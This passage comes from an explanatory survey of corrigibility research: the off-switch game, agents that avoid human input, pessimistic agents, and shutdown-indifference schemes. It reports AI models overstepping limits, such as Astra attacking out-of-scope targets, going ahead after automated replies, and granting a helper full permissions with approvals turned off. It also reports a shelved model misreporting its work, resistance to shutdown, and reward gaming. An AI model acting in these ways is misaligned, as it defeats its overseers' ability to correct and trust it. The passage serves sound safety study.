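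For agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, Neth uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. Such an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, a 90% chance of an improvement counts as 81%. Suppose the action now has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, and the human is right 90% of the time. Acting at once is worth −5 + 0.81 × 15 = 7.15.

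After a "no", the chance that the action is good falls to 50%, which the agent's rule counts as 25%. Acting is then worth −1.25, so the agent stops. If it asks, it therefore gets 10 with a probability of 81%, nothing with 18% and −5 with 1%. By the same rule, asking is worth 6.46, less than the 7.15 from acting without asking. The agent would rather not ask, because a "no" would stop it and half of her "no" answers would be mistakes. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) identifies the general condition: looking for more evidence is irrational when the gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

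An agent's doubt about its own updating has a similar effect. Suppose Alice never errs, but the assistant with the range from −10 to 90 thinks it might misprocess her answer and conclude the opposite. The arithmetic is the same as for a human who errs, so the assistant prefers to book without listening if it puts the chance of misprocessing above about 1.2%. Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubt in advanced agents. Exact updating takes too much computation in general, and even approximating it is hard. A sophisticated enough agent will also recognise that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. Neth writes that if the probability of such an error is above zero, there is some situation in which the agent should reject free information.

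### Is it a mistake to avoid information?

Researchers disagree about whether avoiding information can be rational. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object to worst-case rules for unknown probabilities because these can lead an agent to avoid information, which most economists would consider absurd or irrational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if the kind of risk-avoidance in Buchak's theory is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the aim is to form accurate beliefs.

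Designers could simply not build agents of this kind. Neth concedes that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want agents that share these preferences.

Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such agents. They note that the result depends on how the agent handles a sequence of decisions, which is open to dispute. If the agent committed in advance to a response to each answer, listening would be harmless again. But in both examples above, the best such plan is to act whatever the human says, so the agent would be no more willing to obey.

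Neth explains that an agent bound by the human's answer may refuse to ask because the answer might be wrong, while an agent that can overrule the answer may refuse because it expects to be worse off after hearing it.

A binding answer helps an agent that trusts the human more than itself. If Alice's "no" directly cancels the booking, the assistant that might misread her answer doesn't need to interpret it, and waiting is worth 40.5 again. But for an agent that knows nothing about r, a binding answer makes asking even less attractive, lowering the worst case from 0 to −2.5. Designers can help this agent more by giving it evidence of the human's reliability before it has to choose.

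### Fear that fades when the model fits

In the rules discussed so far, designers set the amount of fear in advance. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes it depend on the evidence. The agent has a set of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also compares how well the best of these models explains the record with how well the best model in a much wider set does. The larger the gap per observation, the more the agent fears that all its own models are wrong, which in effect means a smaller τ in the penalised rule.

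Lanzani illustrates the need for this with a coin. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and a bet wins or loses 1. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's two models put the chance at 90% and 40%. The 40% model is closer to the truth, so an ordinary Bayesian agent settles on it, as Berk's result predicts. It then bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average, though it would lose nothing by staying out.

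An agent can avoid this if its fear that its models are wrong depends on how well they fit the data. The 40% model predicts the tosses worse than the truth does by about 0.08 per toss on a logarithmic scale, and more tosses don't close that gap. Lanzani divides the gap by a constant c to get 1/τ. Applying the penalised rule to this coin shows that if c is below about 0.2, τ settles below about 2.5 and the agent stays out.

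The long-run outcome depends on how fast fear grows with the gap. If no model is right and the agent's behaviour settles down, Lanzani proves that it settles as follows:

| Type of agent | How its fear responds to a poor fit | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Too weakly, because it blames chance | Fully trusts the closest wrong models |
| Statistically sophisticated | In proportion to the gap per observation | Keeps a moderate fear, larger if the closest models fit worse |
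| Demanding | Too strongly, because it expects a good fit quickly | Plans for the worst case that its models don't rule out |

He treats the middle type as the standard of rationality. For a suitable c, and under some conditions, it earns nearly as much in the long run as it could have guaranteed itself whatever happened, and it chooses nearly optimally when one of its models is almost right. An agent whose fear always responds more strongly or more weakly than this fails one of these tests in some problems. But the right c varies by problem, so designers still have to choose it.

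A wrong model can still fit the data well, and this seriously limits deference. If Alice carelessly approves half the resorts she dislikes, a sophisticated assistant would keep worrying that its model is wrong, because its closest explanation predicts that she approves 75%. But if she approves 75%, the false explanation predicts her answers perfectly and the assistant's worry falls to zero. It then books resorts without asking, and Alice loses 10 points each time. More of her answers wouldn't reveal the error, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

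Lanzani's agent is less exposed because it sees the outcomes that determine its payoff. If its model fits the results of the action it keeps taking, it also predicts that action's payoff correctly, so it can be wrong only about actions it doesn't take. Alice's assistant sees her answers but never U, so its model can fit everything it observes even if every booking does harm.

The agent's choices also limit what it observes. Lanzani's guarantee requires that the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes, which rules out problems where each action reveals only its own results. Deciding whether to ask Alice is such a problem, because the assistant learns how she answers only when it asks her. Lanzani reports that the guarantee extends to such problems if the agent is patient enough.

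An agent's fear that its models are wrong may also keep rising and falling if it depends on how well those models fit the data. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain swings in monetary policy. A central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well, so its fear declines. It then tries a more aggressive policy that its models explain badly, so its fear returns and it goes back to the conservative policy. An assistant might likewise ask for months, find that it predicts every answer, stop asking, cause some bad bookings and start asking again. In effect, it tests its model by acting without asking. Alice can probably live with that risk for hotel bookings, but nobody could live with it for a plan that would permanently turn the sky orange.

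### Caution that good predictions can't remove

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst of its most probable models and hands some decisions to a mentor. It keeps one kind of caution however well its models predict. Suppose the assistant is such an agent and has never booked a hotel owned by someone Alice is suing. Its models include the true one and a copy that differs only in that the assistant never earns any reward again after making such a booking. The two models make identical predictions up to that point, so no evidence gathered before then can favour one over the other.

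If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy among the models it plans for, any plan that leads to the booking has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan does, hands the decision to the mentor. Nobody has to anticipate the lawsuit, because the agent's list includes every model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory, and so contains a copy for every event that a computer could recognise within similar limits.

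The drawback is that the agent treats harmless new events in the same way. Its prior gives more weight to copies that differ from the truth in simpler ways, and "a booking in Lisbon" is simpler to describe than "a booking with someone Alice is suing". An assistant pessimistic enough to avoid booking with someone Alice is suing would therefore also avoid booking in Lisbon, until the mentor had done so without disaster.

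The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, is the first to cause a given event. The limit is

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where β is the share of its probability that the agent's shortlist has to cover, w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is how probable the copy is relative to it. Suppose w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred. With β at 95%, the limit comes to 5,000, which guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. To bring it down to 5%, the designers would have to leave only one part in two million of the agent's probability off the shortlist. Cohen and Hutter answer that a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would raise the weight on the true model. If it rose to one half, one part in 4,000 would be enough. Designers would not know w or c, though, so they could only guess how much pessimism they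 need.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent's chance of handing over to the mentor falls to zero in the long run, by which time it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. This is less worrying than when an assistant that has misread Alice stops asking her, because the agent refuses to cause new events whether or not it asks. But the refusal covers only new events. Once the mentor has made one booking with a litigant and the world has carried on, the evidence rules out the copy, and the agent may make more such bookings.

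A corollary of the theorem is that, with high probability, an event that has never happened won't be useful to the agent for getting reward. If neither the agent nor its mentor had ever disabled the off switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would see nothing to gain by disabling it.

The agent doesn't avoid the mentor the way the worst-case agent avoids the human whose r is unknown. Its designers programmed a separate rule for handing over, which doesn't judge the mentor by the worst case. The agent also ignores future hand-overs when it plans, so its calculations give it no reason to prevent them. Neth's objection applies to agents that decide for themselves whether an answer is worth having, but here the designers made that decision in advance.

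All of this assumes that the true model is on the list. Cohen and Hutter made the list so large that they consider the assumption harmless, but an agent can't compute with such a list. They offer no workable algorithm for a powerful agent, and a designer who shortens the list to make it usable is likely to drop the true model. Cohen and Hutter's results about performance and asking hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent would keep consulting its mentor.

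### Copying a mentor and asking when models disagree

Later papers by the same researchers apply pessimism to imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives her a 70% chance of booking a hotel by the sea and a 30% chance of booking one in the city, and another gives each a 50% chance, the agent books by the sea 50% of the time and in the city 30% of the time. It asks her the other 20% of the time.

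The agent asks more often when its models disagree, without calculating whether an answer would be valuable. If any model in the set assigns zero probability to the demonstrator taking an action, the agent never takes that action on its own initiative. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent asks less and less over time, and that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains fairly unlikely with the agent in charge.

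This approach was tested in a small simulation of a travel agency with three demanding clients, who quit if their restaurant recommendations are clearly not to their taste. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, around 4% of the recommendations the clients needed, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The true demonstrator was one of the half million models, so the simulation didn't test what would happen if none of the agent's models were correct.

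*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, uses this imitator to restrain an agent that pursues a reward. Developers of language models commonly penalise a model during training for straying too far from a base model, which imitates human text. The paper argues that this restraint is weak in new situations, because an ordinary imitator can't rule out odd behaviour in a situation it has never seen, particularly if the behaviour is simple, and the agent can exploit that. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when its student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply counted as neutral.

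Replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one makes the restraint, with high probability, at least as strong as it would be with the demonstrator herself. An action she would never take then carries an infinite penalty. The proof again requires the true demonstrator to be among the models.

If the models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so the agent has to refuse to act or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues accept that needing human help may be a significant drawback, and that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit what it achieves.

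The paper does not test its proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computation. Training several models and acting on their lowest estimates might be a start, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the explanations that matter.

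## What have tests with learning agents and language models shown?

The pessimistic imitator is still only a proposal, but researchers have built and tested simpler agents that are uncertain about their objectives. Small robots and agents that play simple games match the theory most closely. Language models match it much less well, though developers now give them long tasks with little supervision.

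### A robot that distrusts its written reward

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. If a different reward function would have produced the same behaviour in those situations, the robot should consider it about as likely as the written one to capture what she wants.

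One test used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer has a map of dirt and grass in mind, and rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then has to cross a map on which 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through them. A robot that doubts the reward takes into account that the designer's map had no lava. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the robot keeps a wide range of possible scores.

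This doubt makes no difference if the robot maximises expected reward, since it then acts on the average of the possible scores. In the tests, the robot therefore planned for the worst of the possible scores. It entered lava less often than the literal robot, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

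Worst-case planning also needs a zero point for rewards. If the starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay there when the rewards are very uncertain. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when zero was the average of what it would have encountered on the designer's map. The off-switch game avoids this choice by assuming that switching off is always worth 0.

The robot in Lavaland has nobody to ask, so the experiment is evidence that uncertainty can produce caution, but not that it produces deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expected that asking the designer questions would be key to fixing this. They also warned that the method fails if none of the candidate reward functions is close to the true one.

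### What a robot does with a correction it can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. For example, a robot arm carries a cup to a table, and a person pushes the arm to correct it. If the robot tracks only the cup's distance from the table, but the person is trying to turn the cup upright, an ordinary learner will wrongly conclude from the push that the person wants a different distance.

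The new robot compares the effort of her push with the least effort that would have changed its tracked features by the same amount. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, she probably wanted something else. The robot estimates the probability that its model explains the push and learns less when that probability is low, so a push the model explains poorly leaves its estimate of her preferences almost unchanged.

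Twelve people tried this robot and a standard learner on four tasks, two of which required them to correct a feature the robot didn't track. In those two tasks, this robot ended up significantly closer than the standard learner to the behaviour the researchers had specified (p = 0.001). In the other two, the robots did equally well. Participants' questionnaire answers differed significantly only on unintended learning, and not on whether the robot had completed the task or understood them. That makes sense, because a robot that discounts a push about the cup's angle still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

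The paper suggests several responses to an unexplained correction. A robot working with a person could stop and ask what she meant. A robot doing its own task near her could dismiss the correction and continue. The robot in the user study discounted corrections and did not ask about them.

Discounting a correction stops the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't make the robot obey. So it doesn't help a person whose reason is missing from the robot's model, like Alice when she orders the hotel with the lift. Someone who shoves the arm away because it is about to hit a child's hand may also be giving a push that the robot can't explain. The burn-in test that Milli and colleagues proposed relies on similar evidence, but their robot responds to unexplained orders by following all later ones.

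The robot can also fail to notice that its model is wrong. The researchers asked 12 people to move the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot didn't track. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that none of its hypotheses fitted the movements. From another, some movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did track. The robot confidently concluded from such a movement that the person cared about the laptop. Alice's careless approvals mislead her assistant in the same way, because a false explanation fits them.

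Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots' models become richer, since a richer model can explain almost any single correction. A robot then needs many varied corrections before it can tell that no hypothesis explains them all. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to give a robot more features than it seems to need. The extra features make it more obedient, but they may also make it harder to detect that an important one is missing.

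### An assistant with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell, Dragan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft while an AI assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block, whoever places it.

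An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their own method separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to choose actions.

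The assistant also needs a model of the person. The researchers compared eight simulated builders, including an approximation of the noisily rational human from the off-switch game. That approximation predicted real players' actions poorly and completed 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with the players' 25%. They chose a simulated builder that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players.

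| Helper | Actions the simulated builder needed | Share of the house built by the helper | Helpfulness rated by real players (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| Assistant trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest.

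This experiment is good evidence that agents uncertain about their objective can be useful on a large scale, and some evidence that they can tolerate an imperfect model of the person. Assistants trained with one simulated builder usually helped the others too. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right. The assistant also acted without asking and relied on the player to undo its mistakes, which is reasonable when a wrong block loses one point. The experiment didn't test whether the assistant would wait before doing something the player couldn't undo.

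Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, treating each chat message as a move in an assistance game. A model that had to help over several messages, without knowing the task at first, would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. They argue that the usual method of training on human ratings discourages such questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly.

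### Language models and the limits of a task

Language models don't visibly hold a prior over what their users want or maximise an expected value, so the theorems about the off-switch game don't predict whether a model will ask before acting, and its behaviour can't refute them. Tests can still measure how often models stop at the limits of a task and what changes that rate.

The wording of instructions can greatly change how often a model goes beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of Astra, then the company's most capable widely released model. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500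 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Astra overstepped more often when the instructions left the question open, which is when an agent in the off-switch game would have more reason to ask. In its analysis of coding tasks, OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour to eagerness to finish and to an assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed, which may explain this result. An assistant that makes this assumption behaves like one with a very small expected loss L, though it need not calculate L.

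Asking permission isn't deference if the agent then goes ahead without an answer. AISI reported that Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its written reasoning had identified the messages as automated. The summary doesn't make clear whether the 27% refers to all runs or only to those in which Astra asked.

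According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI also found that Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a different measurement from the 60 of 499, so the two shouldn't be combined. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests.

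The company's own tests had the opposite result, with Astra overstepping less than its predecessor. They also varied in how clearly the limit was stated:

| Limit the model encounters | GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps | GPT-6 Astra oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command and says not to try similar ones | 5% | 0% |
| The system returns an access error or a policy restriction | 64% | 19% |
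| Nothing is said, but a useful target lies outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

For Sol, an explicit refusal worked far better than an error message or an unstated limit. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. For the bottom row, OpenAI chose the hardest exercises, which gave the model the strongest incentive to cheat. The middle row covers mostly low-stakes situations. All three tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

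### Telling a model when to ask

Developers can also tell a model when it has to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that specify when they must pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase or certain messages. It tested this policy on simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The table gives the rate of bad outcomes without the policy and then with it:

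| Model | All bad outcomes | Unauthorised transactions | Data disclosed to the wrong party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% → 7.2% | 33.5% → 5.3% | 15.4% → 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% → 5.7% | 24.6% → 4.6% | 9.6% → 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% → 8.0% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 14.1% → 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% → 3.0% | 6.8% → 4.3% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about two-fifths of its data disclosures, and it didn't reduce Astra's disclosures at all. This is probably partly because an agent can easily recognise that it should ask before a purchase, while a disclosure can happen in a step that looks routine. If so, written instructions have the same weakness as a prior, because they protect the user only in situations that somebody thought to describe and the agent can recognise.

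Astra did much better than the others even without the policy. OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. The rates don't show whether this training gave the model something like doubt about what its user wants or only a habit of pausing in familiar situations.

A test of the off-switch theory would have to vary the quantities the theory depends on. Researchers could tell a model how likely the user is to object, how much harm an unwanted action would do and how often the user answers wrongly, and check whether the model stops asking near the predicted error threshold. The office tests don't vary these quantities. They also count only bad outcomes, so a model that asked before every step would score very well even though people wouldn't want to use it.

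Overstepping is much rarer in ordinary work than in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, replayed each one up to the last step, and let Sol and Astra finish it with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%).

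One of the flagged cases is close to disabling an off switch. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the fixes under certain conditions. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper every available permission in its connected tools and turned off approval for individual actions, which removed the user's chance to approve many later decisions.

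### When the model thinks it is in a test

All these results come from simulations, and the models sometimes notice they are being tested. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

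This awareness can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. But if it believes its targets are fake, it has less reason to hold back and may behave worse than it would in real use. AISI said it was unclear how much this affected Astra.

A mistaken belief that nothing is real is also dangerous in itself. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. In the off-switch game, an agent that is sure its actions have no real effects would set L to zero, so it would have no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake, however much it doubted its understanding of her preferences. Nobody knows whether the models reasoned this way or produced an excuse, but these incidents are the closest real counterpart to a confident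 agent with a wrong model.

### Shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines the best-known test of whether language models accept shutdown, which Schlatter and colleagues ran at Palisade Research. A model worked through a series of questions and was told partway through that its next request for a question would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise, and may be hard to eliminate, in some leading systems and situations.

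*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist it when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe. The test provides direct evidence only about the weaker claim.

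The wording of the instructions matters here too. A model that has questions left to answer and learns only that a script will shut it down hasn't clearly been told to let the script run. If it continues, it may be prioritizing its assigned task. AISI's results show that a clearer instruction can reduce overstepping about thirtyfold, so a rate of resistance is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was told. This problem doesn't arise in the off-switch game, where the agent always knows that the human has pressed the switch, even if it doubts that she should have.

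### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in most of OpenAI's own tests, but the next version was worse. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises the reasons OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal. The model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking for further instructions, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to the user. The published accounts give no rates for either problem.

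Inaccurate reports matter for deference because a person can correct an agent only if she knows what it has done. In the File Deletion Game, for example, a false report about the code would have led Alice to the wrong decision.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the shelved model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing the task. Jain described the balance between staying within scope and pushing through obstacles as difficult. Striking it is like choosing how uncertain to make the robot in the off-switch game, but a language model has no visible setting for uncertainty. OpenAI has to look for what causes the behaviour in the model's training, change it and measure the behaviour again.

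## Can shutdown be secured without relying on the agent's beliefs?

In the off-switch game, the agent waits only if its own beliefs make waiting worthwhile. Designers could instead write the response to shutdown into the agent's goal, so that the agent responds the same way whatever it believes about Alice or the hotel. Carey's hard-coded shutdown was a crude attempt at this, and it failed once the robot could plan a route around the button. Other proposals try to remove the robot's motive for avoiding the button.

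### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent gets the utility it expected from carrying on. In the earlier example, ordinary work was worth 10, so shutting down is also worth 10, and the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or provoking a press.

The method doesn't need the ordinary reward function to be right. Carey's faulty robot expects far too much reward from the risky option, but its compensation rises to match, so it has no reason to resist a press of the shutdown button.

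The compensation must be exact. If it is 9.5, leaving the button alone is worth 9.85, and the agent will give up to 0.15 points to block the button. If it is 10.5, the agent will give up to 0.35 points to make someone press it.

Even exact compensation gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button's wire runs through ground the agent wants to dig up, and digging there saves 0.1 points. The agent will cut the wire. It will also build a helper that ignores the button if doing so saves 0.1 points. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that indifference removes some incentives concerning shutdown but does not ensure that an agent is honest or that its successors will obey.

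Related methods have trouble with agents that understand their own situation. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that the policy in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. Hudson sees a similar problem in a 2020 proposal by Koen Holtman, which adds a term that cancels the expected effect of an update.

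### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi gives the agent a positive reason to wait. Its utility function has five separate terms, in order of weight:

| Term | How the agent scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off |
| Switch access | Loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
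| Reversibility | Loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could still be met |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, such as the value of the hotel, within a fixed limit |

Suppose every hotel is worth between −100 and 100 points to Alice, and any irreversible step incurs the full reversibility penalty of one unit. Weights of 403, 203, 202, 201 and 1 then satisfy the paper's conditions. Asking instead of booking raises the deference score from −1 to +1, which adds 806 points. Booking without asking could add at most 404 points for truthfulness, 201 for reversibility and 200 for the hotel, or 805 in all. The assistant therefore asks Alice even if it is certain that the hotel is worth 100 points to her and that she answers at random.

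Nayebi proved that in the one-round game, the best policy for such an agent always waits, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and pursues the task only within those limits. This holds regardless of what each player knows or how often the human errs. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant would ask about legacy code as well as modern code.

An error in the task term therefore does much less harm. If Carey's sign error were in the task term, the robot would still propose the risky option, but it would wait, and the human could refuse.

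Errors in the other terms matter more. Nayebi's second theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that an imperfectly trained agent acts unasked, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is the agent's planning error plus four times its largest scoring error, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, the factor is about 2.3, so even a scoring error of 0.1 points, on a scale of hundreds, gives a limit of 93%. Larger weights widen the gaps, but they also magnify errors in the terms they multiply.

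The abstract describes these as mean-squared errors, which are averages. The theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation, which is much harder to check. An agent can have a tiny average error and still badly misjudge a situation it wasn't trained for.

Truthfulness and reversibility are also hard to measure. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with fact-checking tests and reversibility with distances between the model's internal states. He reports that these measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and expects agents that work for hours with tools to need much richer training data. Silence counts as truthful under his definition, so an assistant with a bad task term could still choose which truths to tell Alice. The deference term needs a clear line between acting and waiting, which is simple to draw in a game with three moves but harder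 for a model like Astra, which set up an hourly helper and turned off its approvals.

The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for changing the agent's own values or getting a human to change them. It also measures the agent's impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, whereas the first version compared it with a world in which nothing changed. Nayebi now calls the scheme the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

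The guarantees are weaker over many steps. Helpers inherit the five terms, but the proof that people benefit overall applies only if the task's worst safe outcome is worth at least as much as the most any single step can be worth. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether a hacked agent will ever misbehave, although people can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

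### Putting shutdown orders first

Nayebi's weights are finite, so they work only if the task's value is limited. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the researchers behind the risotto example, looks for a ranking that needs no such limit.

One approach starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's result that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to cause or prevent a press.

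Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the value of shutting down has to depend on whether the human has ordered it. Suppose the assistant gets a bonus of 100 points for obeying Alice's order to shut down or stay on, and each good dinner it books is worth one point. It will obey an order to shut down if 50 dinners remain, but not if 150 remain. An infinite bonus would fix that, but then every obedient plan would be worth infinity, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer a good dinner to a bad one.

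They solve this with a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares two plans by whether they comply with the shutdown order, and considers the dinners only to break a tie. Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean, because no number of dinners can outweigh complying with one shutdown order.

The agent probably couldn't learn this ranking from examples. If the records of Alice's choices don't include whether she had ordered a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever outcome she preferred more often, and it will either block shutdown or cause it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest that designers build in the shutdown layer by hand and let the agent learn only the task layer. They leave open how to implement the ranking in practice. Current language models don't reliably follow such rankings. Benavoli and colleagues cite a finding by Schlatter's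 team that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

Their proof assumes that human error affects only the task layer, because an order to shut down is simple enough for anyone to get right. Strict priority works badly for vaguer rules. In their example, a robot that ranks "do not kill" above every errand may never drive to fetch coffee, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier because the order is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

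This still relies on uncertainty in the task layer, where the agent decides whether to ask by weighing its doubts against the human's errors. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that their results, like the original ones, fail if the human and the AI have different beliefs about the world, as in the File Deletion Game.

In their paper, the human has the incomplete preferences. If Alice can answer that two hotels are incomparable, she no longer looks erratic, and the assistant again never does better on every count by bypassing a rational Alice. Thornley instead proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete. His agent can rank two plans that end tonight, or two that run for 100 evenings, but it has no preference between futures of different lengths, so it has no reason to give anything up to stay on. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent treats a tiny chance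 of surviving a shutdown order as if it were certain.

### The corrigibility transformation

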